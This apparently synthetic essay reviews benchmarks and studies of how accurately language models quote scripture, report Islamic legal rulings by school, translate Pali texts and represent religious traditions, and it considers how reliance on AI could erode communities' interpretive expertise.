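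A developer can go further and have ordinary software insert the quotation. The model chooses a reference, and the program copies the passage from a stored text. The wording is then as accurate as the stored text. *QUILL* (2024) applied the same principle to quotations in general. When an older model, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, produced quotations from memory, more than half were not genuine. A system that selected quotations from a database scored perfectly on authenticity because the database contained only genuine ones. YouVersion, which has declined to add an open-ended chatbot, already uses AI in this limited way. When someone searches for comfort in grief, the AI retrieves existing Bible passages.

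Retrieval-based assistants are also in wide use. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023. It searches the Quran, hadith collections, a fiqh encyclopedia and commentaries, and its instructions are to answer only from what it finds and to attach citations. The number of conversations shows that the design is practical, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant's quotations are exact.

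Retrieval can still fetch the wrong passage. The second part of IslamicEval tested this by having systems search 1,266 Quran passages and 2,254 hadith for those that answer a question. The hadith came from a condensed edition of Sahih al-Bukhari, one of the six collections. Some questions had no answer in either source, and systems were supposed to return nothing for those. Eight teams competed on 51 questions. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if a system ranks every passage that answers the question above every passage that doesn't. The best team, Burhan, scored 0.34, even though its system rephrased the questions with a language model and reordered the results in a separate step.

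One reason for the low scores is that specialists disagreed about what counts as an answer. Three of them judged each passage, and their agreement was only 0.28 for the Quran and 0.24 for hadith, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A majority vote settled most disputes, so a system could lose points for returning a passage that one of the three specialists thought was a good answer.

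### How well models catch misquotations

The first part of IslamicEval is the best evidence on whether a model can act as a checker. Five teams built systems to find the quotations in an AI-written answer, judge whether each was correct, and correct the ones that weren't. All the teams could search the full text of the Quran and the hadith collections. The table compares the best scores with those a program would get by giving the same response every time.

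| Task | Best team | Best score | Same response every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations | Burhan AI | 90.1% | 36.2% (no quotations) |
| Judge each quotation | TCE | 89.8% | 70.0% (all correct) |
| Correct the false ones | HUMAIN | 68.2% | 67.5% (none can be corrected) |

The F1 score for finding quotations penalises both missed quotations and text wrongly marked as quotation. Burhan AI's best system was a model that could write and run code. A system trained on text built from rules and templates scored only 67%, because models phrase and distort quotations in more ways than those rules and templates covered.

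To judge quotations, TCE first searched for the closest genuine passage, matching words for the Quran and short runs of letters for hadith. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the two, strictly for the Quran and more leniently for hadith. The 89.8% accuracy is therefore for a model that was given the source text. The figure also doesn't show whether the system missed false quotations or rejected genuine ones, a difference that matters to a congregation deciding whether to believe a preacher. Since 30% of the quotations were false and the system misjudged about 10% of all quotations, it caught at least two-thirds of the false ones. It caught all of them only if every mistake was a rejection of a genuine quotation.

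Only two teams described a system for correcting misquotations, and both scored about the same as a program that labels every false quotation uncorrectable. The system from HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, scored less than one point higher than that program, and Burhan AI's scored slightly lower. HUMAIN's system looked for an exact match, then for the longest sequence of characters in common, and finally used a model to rank the candidates by meaning. The scoring was strict, requiring the corrected text to match the complete verse or hadith with almost all of its vowel marks. Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025), who built HUMAIN's system, conclude that detection is highly achievable but that meaningful correction remains limited.

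The 67.5% also means that the annotators found nothing to restore in about two-thirds of the false quotations in this part of the test, so most of them were not slightly garbled scripture. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that it would be better to prevent such errors during writing, by restricting models to authentic sources, than to repair them afterwards.

The test has limits. A single annotator marked each answer, and the judging and correcting tasks each used only 104 answers.

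### Declining to answer when models disagree

Every system in IslamicEval had to give a verdict on every quotation. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin let a system abstain when disagreement among models was high. They took seven sets of outputs from models of different families and measured how far each set departed from the majority on a given quotation. The abstract doesn't name the models.

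For a system that can abstain, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. On IslamicEval's correction task, Rushdi and colleagues reached 94% accuracy while abstaining on 44% of cases, so coverage was 56% and selective risk was 6%. Out of 100 false quotations, their system would leave 44 for someone else and get about three wrong. HUMAIN's system, which handled every case, would get about 32 wrong. The comparison is rough because Rushdi and colleagues used the competition's development set, the smaller batch of examples that teams practised on, as the organisers hadn't released the answers to the final test.

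A low error rate can be misleading when the sample is small, so Rushdi and colleagues chose the cut-off for disagreement using a statistical upper limit on the error rate, not just the observed rate. For example, if a system gets 3 out of 50 answers wrong, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The researchers also raised the limit to account for having tried several cut-offs, since the best one may have done well partly by chance.

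Abstention works only if models that are wrong tend to disagree, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that they often agree. Models may also agree most easily when a quotation is pure invention and the right response is that there is nothing to restore. The 44 quotations left over would then include many of the difficult cases, in which a real verse has been distorted. Someone with a searchable text and some Arabic could resolve many of them, but a community without such a person would have to leave them unresolved.

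### Results for newer models

The newest models in these studies did much better as checkers, at least on one narrow task. *Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) tested models on pictures of Quran quotations like those people share in messaging apps. The researchers paired each of 100 verses in English with its true reference and three false ones: a nearby verse, a distant verse in the same chapter, and a verse from another chapter with similar words. They drew every pair in six designs, some with decorative borders or a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation", which made 2,400 images. The models had to decide whether the quotation and reference matched, without looking anything up.

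GPT-5.5 accepted none of the false references and rejected only 0.17% of the true ones. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 4.7% of the false ones, mostly references to a nearby verse. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 accepted about 15% and 16%. The eight models with downloadable weights accepted between 52% and 99%, and several of them approved almost every reference, true or false. All 12 models could read the reference in the image, so an inability to read it doesn't explain the failures.

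The weaker models were also easy to sway. InternVL3.5-38B accepted 69% of false references on plain images and 89% when a header labeled the citation as verified. Telling models to ignore such decoration helped some of them accept fewer false references, but often they also rejected more genuine ones. With the warning, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 43% of false references, down from 52%, but rejected 46% of genuine ones, up from 36%. The models could abstain but almost never did.

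GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on false references, but the 1,800 false images show only 300 different pairings. Even if the pairings were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. Every quotation was real scripture and only the reference could be false, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would notice a changed word or an invented hadith. The test also doesn't cover Arabic.

*Jais 2* (2026) reports a more modest result for Arabic, with its 70-billion-parameter model scoring 81.4% on IslamicEval's judging task, close to the strongest multilingual models in the comparison. The models answered from memory in a multiple-choice format, so the score isn't strictly comparable with TCE's 89.8% from 2025, but it is no evidence that larger models no longer need to look things up. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

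### What an exact match cannot settle

A program can compare two strings of Hebrew in a community where nobody reads Hebrew. This check could outlast the community's interpreters, as long as the program works and someone preserves a trustworthy copy of the text. But it only establishes that certain words appear in a certain edition.

The edition itself can be disputed. Muslims recognise several traditional readings of the Quran, which differ in small ways. In the opening chapter, one calls God the "master" of the Day of Judgement and another the "king", and in Arabic script the difference can be a single mark. A strict comparison with an edition of one reading would flag the other as an error. Similarly, a checker that searches only the six collections would treat a hadith found only elsewhere as an invention. Finding a hadith in a collection also does not prove that Muhammad said it, which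 is why scholars grade the chains of transmitters.

If the quotation is a translation, an exact match shows that the assistant copied the translator correctly, but searching the English text can't establish whether the translator understood the original.

Many answers contain no exact quotation or full reference that a checker could match to a source. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that fabrication was much rarer than incomplete citation, such as "A Hadith states" with no book or number. The results differ from those of IslamicEval, where most of the false quotations were beyond correction, because models in IslamicEval were told to quote evidence and so had many more chances to invent it. An assistant can avoid misquotation entirely by paraphrasing vaguely, but this can make its answers harder to check.

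An accurate quotation can also mislead. Psalm 14 contains the words "There is no God," but the psalmist attributes them to a fool. IslamicEval's annotators checked the wording of quotations but not whether they were relevant to the question. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition would add a relevance task limited to models of at most 13 billion parameters. Even a good score on that task would cover only the passages an assistant included. If it quotes three verses that support a ruling and leaves out a fourth that complicates it, all three will pass an exact-match check, and only someone who knows the fourth verse will notice the omission.

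## How accurately models report what a tradition teaches

An assistant can quote every verse correctly and still misreport the law that scholars have drawn from those verses. Checking for such errors requires a standard of correctness, and a tradition with several recognised schools has more than one.

A widow might ask an assistant whether she may marry without a guardian, the male relative who customarily concludes a marriage on a woman's behalf. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on much the same question and lists the answers of the four main Sunni schools. The marriage is valid in the Hanafi school, where the guardian can only object to it, but invalid in the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools.

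"No, the marriage would be invalid" is therefore true in three schools, but a Hanafi widow who believes it may give up a marriage that her own school allows. "Yes" could lead a Maliki widow into a marriage that her family regards as void. Qualified scholars would defend either answer, but both mislead because they present one ruling as Islam's only ruling. Giving the majority answer doesn't solve this, since Sunni Muslims treat the four schools as equally valid and don't settle such questions by vote.

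An examiner could mark the assistant's answer in at least three ways. If the question names a school, the examiner could check that the answer gives that school's ruling. If the question names none, the examiner could require a fair account of the disagreement. The examiner could also check whether the widow received her own school's ruling, which the assistant can reliably give only if it finds out which school that is. "Hanafis allow it and the other three schools don't" is a fair account of the disagreement, but it is little help to a widow who doesn't know which school her family follows.

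A fair account may also need to include the schools' reasons. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad is reported to have done this for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet, which other Muslims should not copy. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reply that anyone who claims such a privilege must produce evidence for it. An assistant that quotes the report word for word and concludes that the prayer is prescribed has sided with the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, and checking the quotation would not reveal this.

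### A multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge

Abdelaal and colleagues' benchmark has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on fiqh. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Averaged over the three subjects, scores ranged from 39.8% for the old GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

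The best models did worse on Islamic law (fiqh) than on scripture. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.3% on the Quran, 93.0% on hadith and 89.1% on fiqh. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran and 90.8% on hadith, but only 72.7% on fiqh. One recurring mistake was giving a ruling from a different school than the one named in the question, which would mislead the widow.

Retrieval may also help less with law than with scripture. Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic system that looks up Islamic sources, scored 94.4% on the Quran, while Fanar, a general model from the same developer, scored 56.9%. On fiqh, or Islamic law, they scored 77.4% and 74.5%. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the systems may differ in other ways, but the result makes sense because a legal question can require finding several rulings and understanding how they fit together, while a verse is in one place.

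Models also had difficulty grading hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.9% on this task and over 95% on each of the other hadith tasks. Even the 82.9% may overstate how well it detects forgeries, because Abdelaal and colleagues used lines of Arabic poetry as the "fabricated" hadith. A competent forger would imitate the style of hadith, but a model could reject these lines simply because they don't sound like hadith.

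### Which school a model favours

Another part of the test measures whether models favor one school over the others. In this part, 800 of the fiqh questions, including the one about the guardian, name no school, and each option is correct in one of the four schools. A model that favors none should choose each school's ruling about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time.

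Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's figure of 35.6% for one school. In 800 answers, that share would give a chi-squared statistic (a measure of departure from an even split) of at least 48, well above the significance threshold of about 15. Either the test used far fewer answers or one of the figures is wrong.

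It is also doubtful that an even split is what users need. Let $p_k$ be the share of users who follow school $k$, and $q_k$ the share of answers in which the model gives that school's ruling. On questions where all four rulings differ, the chance that an unlabelled answer matches the user's own school is

$$\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

When the four Sunni schools of law each give a different ruling, a model that splits its answers evenly among them would match the user's school 25% of the time, whoever the users are. In a community that is 70% Hanafi, a model that always gave the Hanafi ruling would match 70% of users and be wrong for the rest. Over many questions, the evenly split model would also give each user a combination of rulings that no school teaches. An assistant can do better than either model by labeling each ruling with its school or asking which school the user follows.

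### Open questions about Islamic law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on answers they write themselves instead of multiple-choice questions, which people rarely give an assistant. An expert in Islamic law read 38 legal texts covering 1,200 years and seven schools (the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiri school and two Shia schools). The expert wrote 271 questions with answers from these texts, and the team developed them into 718 items of 13 kinds. OpenAI's o3 then graded nine models' answers against the expert's. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers correct and 21.25% containing hallucinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.63% correct and had the lowest hallucination rate, 19.18%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 30.96% correct.

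Elmahjub and colleagues counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether or not it was fabricated, along with partly correct answers that contained invented material. Of GPT-5's answers, 13.7% were incorrect and about 7.5% mixed correct and invented material, for a hallucination rate of 21.25%. The mixed answers are probably harder for a layperson to catch, since the parts the reader can confirm make the rest seem credible.

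The 67.65% average weights all 13 tasks equally, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. Across all 718 questions, GPT-5 got 553 right, or 77%. But the 267-question task mainly asks whether a named book discusses a certain concept, and a model could probably do well on it by always saying yes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.8% on that task, higher than GPT-5. Without it, GPT-5 got 303 of 451 questions right, or 67%, so the published average is a reasonable summary. The table shows how much GPT-5's results varied.

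| Task | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a book discusses a concept | 267 | 94% |
| Say whether an author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 47% |
| List the conditions of a ruling | 34 | 47% |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 78% |
| Apply a ruling to new facts by analogy | 12 | 50% |
| Compare positions across schools | 5 | 60% |

GPT-5 was much better at explaining rulings than at listing their conditions, although the expert had classed explanation as the harder task. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can generalise about legal principles but lack exact knowledge of the texts. The scoring probably also contributes, because an explanation can be right in substance, while a list of six conditions is fully correct only if it includes all six. A model that gives each condition 88% of the time, independently of the others, will give all six only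 46% of the time.

Only 12 questions required models to apply a ruling to new facts, which is what a person usually wants from a fatwa. GPT-5 got nine right without worked examples and six after being shown some. The sample is too small to show whether the examples hurt its performance or how good GPT-5 is at this task.

Elmahjub and colleagues also ran a test closer to checking a preacher's claim, using 51 questions that each contained a false assumption. One was about *salam*, a contract in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. They told the model that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to specify eight things, and asked it to list them. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, some of them invented.

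After seeing worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 false assumptions, GPT-5 accepted nine, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. GPT-5 was the most accurate model overall but accepted more than twice as many false assumptions as Claude, so a model's rank as a source is only a rough guide to how it would rank as a checker of claims.

### Accuracy and abstention by school

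All nine models in that study abstained on fewer than 4% of questions. Atif and colleagues looked more closely at whether models can detect gaps in their knowledge. Their benchmark, FiqhQA, takes 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait. Each question has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and English, which makes 960 items, and every item names the school in the question.

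Of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4o was the most accurate in English, with 46% of answers fully correct, 38% partly correct and 17% wrong. In Arabic it tied for first with 28% fully correct. Every model did worse in Arabic, even though the English version was translated from the Arabic source.

To test abstention, Atif and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. They used a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions, which left about five answers, nearly all of them correct. In English it declined only 20%. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% of them wrong. A more strongly worded warning made GPT-4o more cautious, but under that warning Fanar declined only 4% of the English questions and got 54% wrong. The same instruction can therefore make one model decline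 most questions and barely affect another. A model that declines nine questions in ten will seldom mislead anyone, but it answers too few for a community to use it as its main check.

### Why multiple-choice scores are higher

Four models appear in both of the 2026 studies, and all of them did much better on the multiple-choice test.

| Model | Multiple-choice fiqh (Abdelaal and colleagues) | Open questions (Elmahjub and colleagues) |
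|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3% | 46.8% |

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score with four options is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If a model guesses blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 83.5% corresponds to knowing 78% of the answers. Such guessing would account for about a third of the 16-point difference between GPT-5's scores. A model that can rule out one or two options will gain more from guessing. It may recognise the Shafi'i ruling on group prayer when the ruling is listed beside three others, but fail to produce it unprompted.

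Open answers also give a model more ways to go wrong. It can leave out a condition, add one that doesn't exist or credit the right ruling to the wrong jurist. GPT-4o scored 78.5% on multiple-choice fiqh in Arabic, but only 28% of its Arabic answers in FiqhQA were fully correct. Another 53% were partly correct, so 81% were at least partly right. Partial knowledge is often enough to pick the right option, but a person who acts on a partly correct ruling may still do the wrong thing. FiqhQA's grading was also strict, since an answer could lose marks for relevant information that nobody had asked for.

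The tests also differ in their sources. The multiple-choice questions on fiqh all come from one well-known encyclopedia, whereas Elmahjub and colleagues chose texts that are less common online, so that models would be less likely to have memorised them. The multiple-choice scores are probably the better guide to how models handle standard rulings, and Elmahjub and colleagues' scores are probably better for obscure material. No model in either study is newer than early 2026. Given how much scores rose from one generation to the next, current models would probably do better on both tests.

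### Scoring a translation when translators disagree

Translation questions can also have several correct answers. *Dukkha*, a central term in Buddhist scripture, is "suffering" in most English translations, but the American monk Thanissaro translates it as "stress". A benchmark that compared a model's translation only with Thanissaro's would penalise "suffering".

Metzger and Phophichit (2026), in *PaliBench*, address this by using several human translations. Their benchmark contains 1,700 passages of the Pali canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, each with English versions by the monks Sujato, Thanissaro and Bodhi. They had ten models translate the passages and used several automatic measures to score how similar the results were to the human versions. The measures ranked the models in much the same order. The models varied widely in reliability and in how often their translations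 strayed far in meaning from the human ones.

This method doesn't treat any single translator as the authority, which suits a tradition without an authoritative translator. But similarity to human translations is an imperfect sign of accuracy, because a translation that omits a "not" can closely resemble them and mean the opposite. The models may also have seen these translations in training, since Sujato's and Thanissaro's are freely available online. High scores on well-translated scriptures are therefore weak evidence of how accurately models translate texts that nobody has translated, for which a community without Pali readers would depend on the model most.

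### What accurate answers leave out

All of these tests look for mistakes in a model's answer, or for missing parts of an answer that the examiner already knows. An answer can also mislead without containing anything false. *3 warnings every Christian needs before asking AI spiritual questions* (Youssef, 2026) describes research which found that AI answers to Christian questions are often "doctrinally accurate but dangerously incomplete". The study calls this doctrinal flattening.

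Suppose a Catholic teenager asks an assistant what Communion means and reads that Christians share bread and wine to remember Jesus's last meal with his disciples. This is true, and nearly every church would accept it, but it leaves out the Catholic belief that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, which many Protestants do not share.

Fact-checking misses this because it measures only the first of these two quantities:

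$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{needed claims in the answer}}{\text{all needed claims}}$$

An answer that makes three claims, all true, is 100% accurate, but if a good answer needed five claims and this one includes only two of them, it is 40% complete. Only someone who already knows the tradition will notice what is missing, so omissions are among the errors a community is most likely to overlook as it loses its interpreters.

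In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) treats "tradition-flattening" as a separate type of failure. Examples include answering a Catholic's question as if the person were a Baptist, and blending several views of Communion into a vague consensus. Chao's benchmark has 120 scenarios: 25 on core doctrines such as the Trinity, 35 on matters that divide churches, 25 on less certain questions and 35 on pastoral care. Chao tested 14 models with different instructions, and a panel of three AI models graded 8,792 responses.

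Telling a model to compare perspectives helped with questions that divide churches, but it could make answers worse on core doctrines and in urgent pastoral situations. If a user asks whether Christians believe in the resurrection, a survey of opinions can make a central belief look optional. To avoid this, the assistant has to identify which disagreements the tradition itself regards as legitimate.

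Tools built for Bible study can have the opposite fault. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* reports that researchers found many of the chatbots' answers clear and pastoral in tone. But the chatbots regularly presented one interpretation of a passage as definitive, with little reference to historical or sacramental readings. A reader who didn't know of other interpretations would have no reason to ask for them.

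### When models don't mention religion

An assistant can also leave a tradition out altogether. A consortium of four American universities with religious ties, led by Brigham Young University, has studied this with a set of tests called the AllFaith Benchmark. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the questions mentioned religion, and an answer received full marks if it referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, about 8% of answers did.

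Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up. Respondents considered religion relevant to questions about grief and loss 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. For ethical questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to friends, the figures were 45% and 5%.

These figures exaggerate the typical gap because Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. They also asked people what they would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which may differ from what people want from an assistant. The grading was debatable in places. For example, they present one GPT-5.4 answer as having no religious content, but it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

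Some omissions may also not be faults. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues list the absence of creation narratives as an example of the problem. Many religious people would have wanted just the number. The criticism is stronger for a question about coping with guilt, because many traditions have practices of confession and repentance for that purpose. BYU announced the results under a headline that all major models "ignore faith", but the paper explicitly does not interpret them as anti-religious bias.

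If a model says nothing about a tradition, it makes no claim that anyone could check. A mourner who receives only secular advice hasn't learned anything false about Judaism, but may never find out that Judaism has detailed mourning customs. Over many such conversations, a community's members could lose touch with parts of their tradition without the model stating anything false.

### Advice about changing religion

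The consortium's other main test examined what models choose to say about different faiths. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell a model that they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tested 20 models on all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated a sample of 28 replies, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

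For each group $r$, let $J_r$ be a model's average rating when the user wants to join and $L_r$ its average when the user wants to leave. The model's asymmetry is the average difference over all $R$ groups:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|J_r - L_r|$$

A model scores zero if it encourages or discourages every change equally. All 20 models scored above zero, and Grok 4.20 scored highest. On average, models favoured joining over leaving for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Models disagreed about some groups. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured joining Buddhism over leaving it, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 favoured leaving.

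Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias, since religions differ in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept converts. But the replies show how accurate statements can create a slant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving. The historical record and former members' accounts support both points. A user would need to know what Claude says about comparable problems in other religions to judge whether the reply was fair, but a single user sees only one conversation.

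### Oral and practical knowledge

Israelsen and colleagues left tribal and folk religions for future research, and none of the other benchmarks covers them, so nobody can say how accurate models are about most of the world's oral traditions. Models probably do badly on these traditions, because they can learn only from what somebody has recorded.

The Gitxsan people of British Columbia have histories called *adaawk*, which tell of the ancestors and territory of each of their houses (extended kinship groups). In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), a land claim by the Gitxsan and the neighbouring Wet'suwet'en, the Supreme Court of Canada described how the Gitxsan maintain these histories. They perform the adaawk at important feasts, which also serve as a check because anyone who questions a detail can object. The Court ruled that the trial judge was wrong to refuse to give the adaawk independent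 weight as evidence.

The judgment is online, so a model has very likely learned from it. But it covers what an adaawk is in far more detail than the contents of any particular one. A model could therefore explain the institution well but have almost no basis for checking a version someone told at a feast last month. If anthropologists or lawyers wrote down a particular history, the model learns that one telling, without the objections that guests may have raised at later feasts.

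A transcript cannot record some kinds of knowledge. During the trial, the Gitxsan elder Mary Johnson sang a song that belonged to her house's history, although the judge protested that he had a "tin ear". A written record can preserve the words she sang, but not how she sang them. Similarly, cooks learn to judge the dough for a ritual bread, and mourners learn when to stop wailing, by watching others and being corrected. They may never have put what they know into words.

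More data would help, but gaps in the record are sometimes deliberate. Many Indigenous communities restrict who may tell a story, and in what season or company. Publishing such a story to make a model more accurate would break the tradition's rules, so the people who know the story will remain the only check on claims about it.

### Who writes the answer key

Somebody has to decide whose teaching counts in a benchmark for a religious tradition. Bierzyński, in *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era*, compared 15 models with 20 statements from a 2019 decree of the Polish bishops on preparing couples for marriage. The decree is a clear standard, but a model could report Protestant teaching perfectly and still score badly against it. *AI Christian Benchmark*, from the evangelical organisation The Gospel Coalition, tested seven models on whether Jesus rose from the dead. DeepSeek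 R1's answer described the resurrection as foundational to Christian belief, while a Llama model's answer was that the empirical evidence was limited. The Llama answer is about what historians can establish rather than what Christianity teaches, so its grade depends on which of the two the examiner thinks the user was asking about.

The answer key must also be right, and very few people may have checked it. For the fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU, several OpenAI models extracted the rulings from the encyclopedia and wrote the questions. One professor at Al-Azhar University then reviewed 213 of the 4,000 questions, approved 207, asked for minor changes to three and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school. If those 213 are typical, the professor would have rejected about 56 questions in the full set. Without this review, nobody would have known that the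 errors were few enough for the scores to be useful.

Mistakes in an answer key can also create false patterns. In FiqhQA, GPT-4o did best on the Hanafi school, with 56% of its English answers fully correct, against 37% for the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues suggest the reason is that more Hanafi material is available online. But they also say their team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where it noticed problems, so some of the gap could come from a more accurate Hanafi key.

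If human experts become scarce, developers will be tempted to let models write and check the keys by themselves. Suppose a key is wrong on a share $w$ of questions. A model answers a fraction $a$ of the other questions correctly, and repeats a fraction $s$ of the key's mistakes. Its score will be

$$(1-w)\,a + w\,s$$

If a model writes the answer key for a test on a tradition and gets 10% of the answers wrong, a perfect model will score 90%, because it loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. A second model might get 90% of the other questions right and repeat 90% of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same texts as the model that wrote the key. It would also score 90%, although at most 82% of its answers would be correct. Only someone who knows the tradition independently of the two models being tested could tell which one to trust.

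An answer key written by experts would remain useful after they died. Elmahjub and colleagues keep 80% of their questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and a community could use a private set like this for decades to check whether an update had made a model worse. But without experts, nobody could add reliable questions about new situations or settle a dispute over an old answer. Grading would also become less certain. Elmahjub and colleagues could rely on o3's grades because two experts had independently marked 140 of the same answers, and their marks largely matched o3's. Anyone who replaced o3 with a newer grader would need experts to repeat that comparison.

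PaliBench also depends on human expertise because its method needs several independent translations of the same text. The only complete English version of Kli Yakar is the one that Claude drafted and a rabbi corrected, so a benchmark based on it would partly compare new models with an old one.

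## How reliance on models could reduce interpretive expertise

The mistakes that benchmarks find in models' answers matter less in a community that still has people who can spot them. Reliance on assistants could make such people scarcer, but only if members or interpreters hand over work they used to do themselves.

### How far people trust AI's spiritual advice

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,514 US adults conducted in November 2025. Overall, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 34% of practising Christians, 39% of Generation Z and 44% of millennials.

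A person could agree with that statement without relying on AI, because they might trust neither pastors nor chatbots. Among practising Christians, 60% disagreed with the statement, 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72% worried that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. People with these worries have a reason to check an AI's answers, but they may not be able to.

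Trust in a model also may not match its accuracy. El Ganadi cites experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers and became more confident when an explanation was longer, even if it was no more accurate.

Reliance on a model depends on what people do after they read its answer. SpaceDaily carries an interview with Nica, a 28-year-old Anglican from the Philippines who uses ChatGPT almost daily to study scripture, although her pastor wants her to stop. She calls it "an added layer", and she and her husband still have spiritual mentors. Her community has lost little if she takes the difficult questions to those mentors, but a survey about trust might not show any change if she gradually stops asking them.

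### When clergy consult the same models

Only 12% of pastors would trust AI with spiritual growth, compared with 48% of practising Christians. But in separate findings on AI in ministry, Barna reports that only 13% of American pastors don't use it at all. About 36% use it to research biblical or theological topics, and 24% to write or edit sermons. Barna says that sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, but the earlier figure, 12%, is the share of pastors who were comfortable with the practice. Some of the rest may have been doing it anyway, so the two figures don't measure growth.

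A pastor who relies on the same model as the congregation catches fewer of the model's errors. Suppose members bring a pastor 100 wrong answers from an assistant, and the pastor, working from books and training, would catch 80. If the pastor instead puts 36 of the questions to the same model and accepts its answers, only the other 64 are checked independently, and the pastor catches about 51. This probably exaggerates the effect of current habits, because the 36 comes from Barna's figure for the share of pastors who have ever done such research with AI, not the share of questions they settle that way. A pastor who verifies the model's answers in a commentary catches as many errors as before.

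A preacher who uses an AI assistant can also introduce an error, and a listener who checks the sermon with the same assistant may get the same error.

### AI-generated religious teachers

Barna's figures cover one country and mostly one religion. For other places and faiths, the evidence is mostly follower counts and individual stories. In August 2026 America Magazine carried a Religion News Service report on Yang Mun, an AI-generated character who appears as an elderly Buddhist monk and has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. His accounts sell books and a healing programme. "Rabbi Goldman", another AI-generated character, had over 1.5 million followers before the platform removed him. His videos promoted a $9 guide to investing "like the Jews", which repackaged an old antisemitic stereotype.

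Some followers plainly took Yang Mun for a real monk, though his follower count doesn't show how many people relied on him as a teacher. The Federal, an Indian news site, describes a woman who learned he wasn't real only when a friend told her. Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) reports that commenters thanked him for "educating" them.

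Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, had looked at the account for only a few minutes when she opened a video in which the monk told people with back pain to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days. She said at once that this was not Buddhist. She could tell because she knew what Buddhists teach, and the followers who most needed that knowledge were the least likely to have it.

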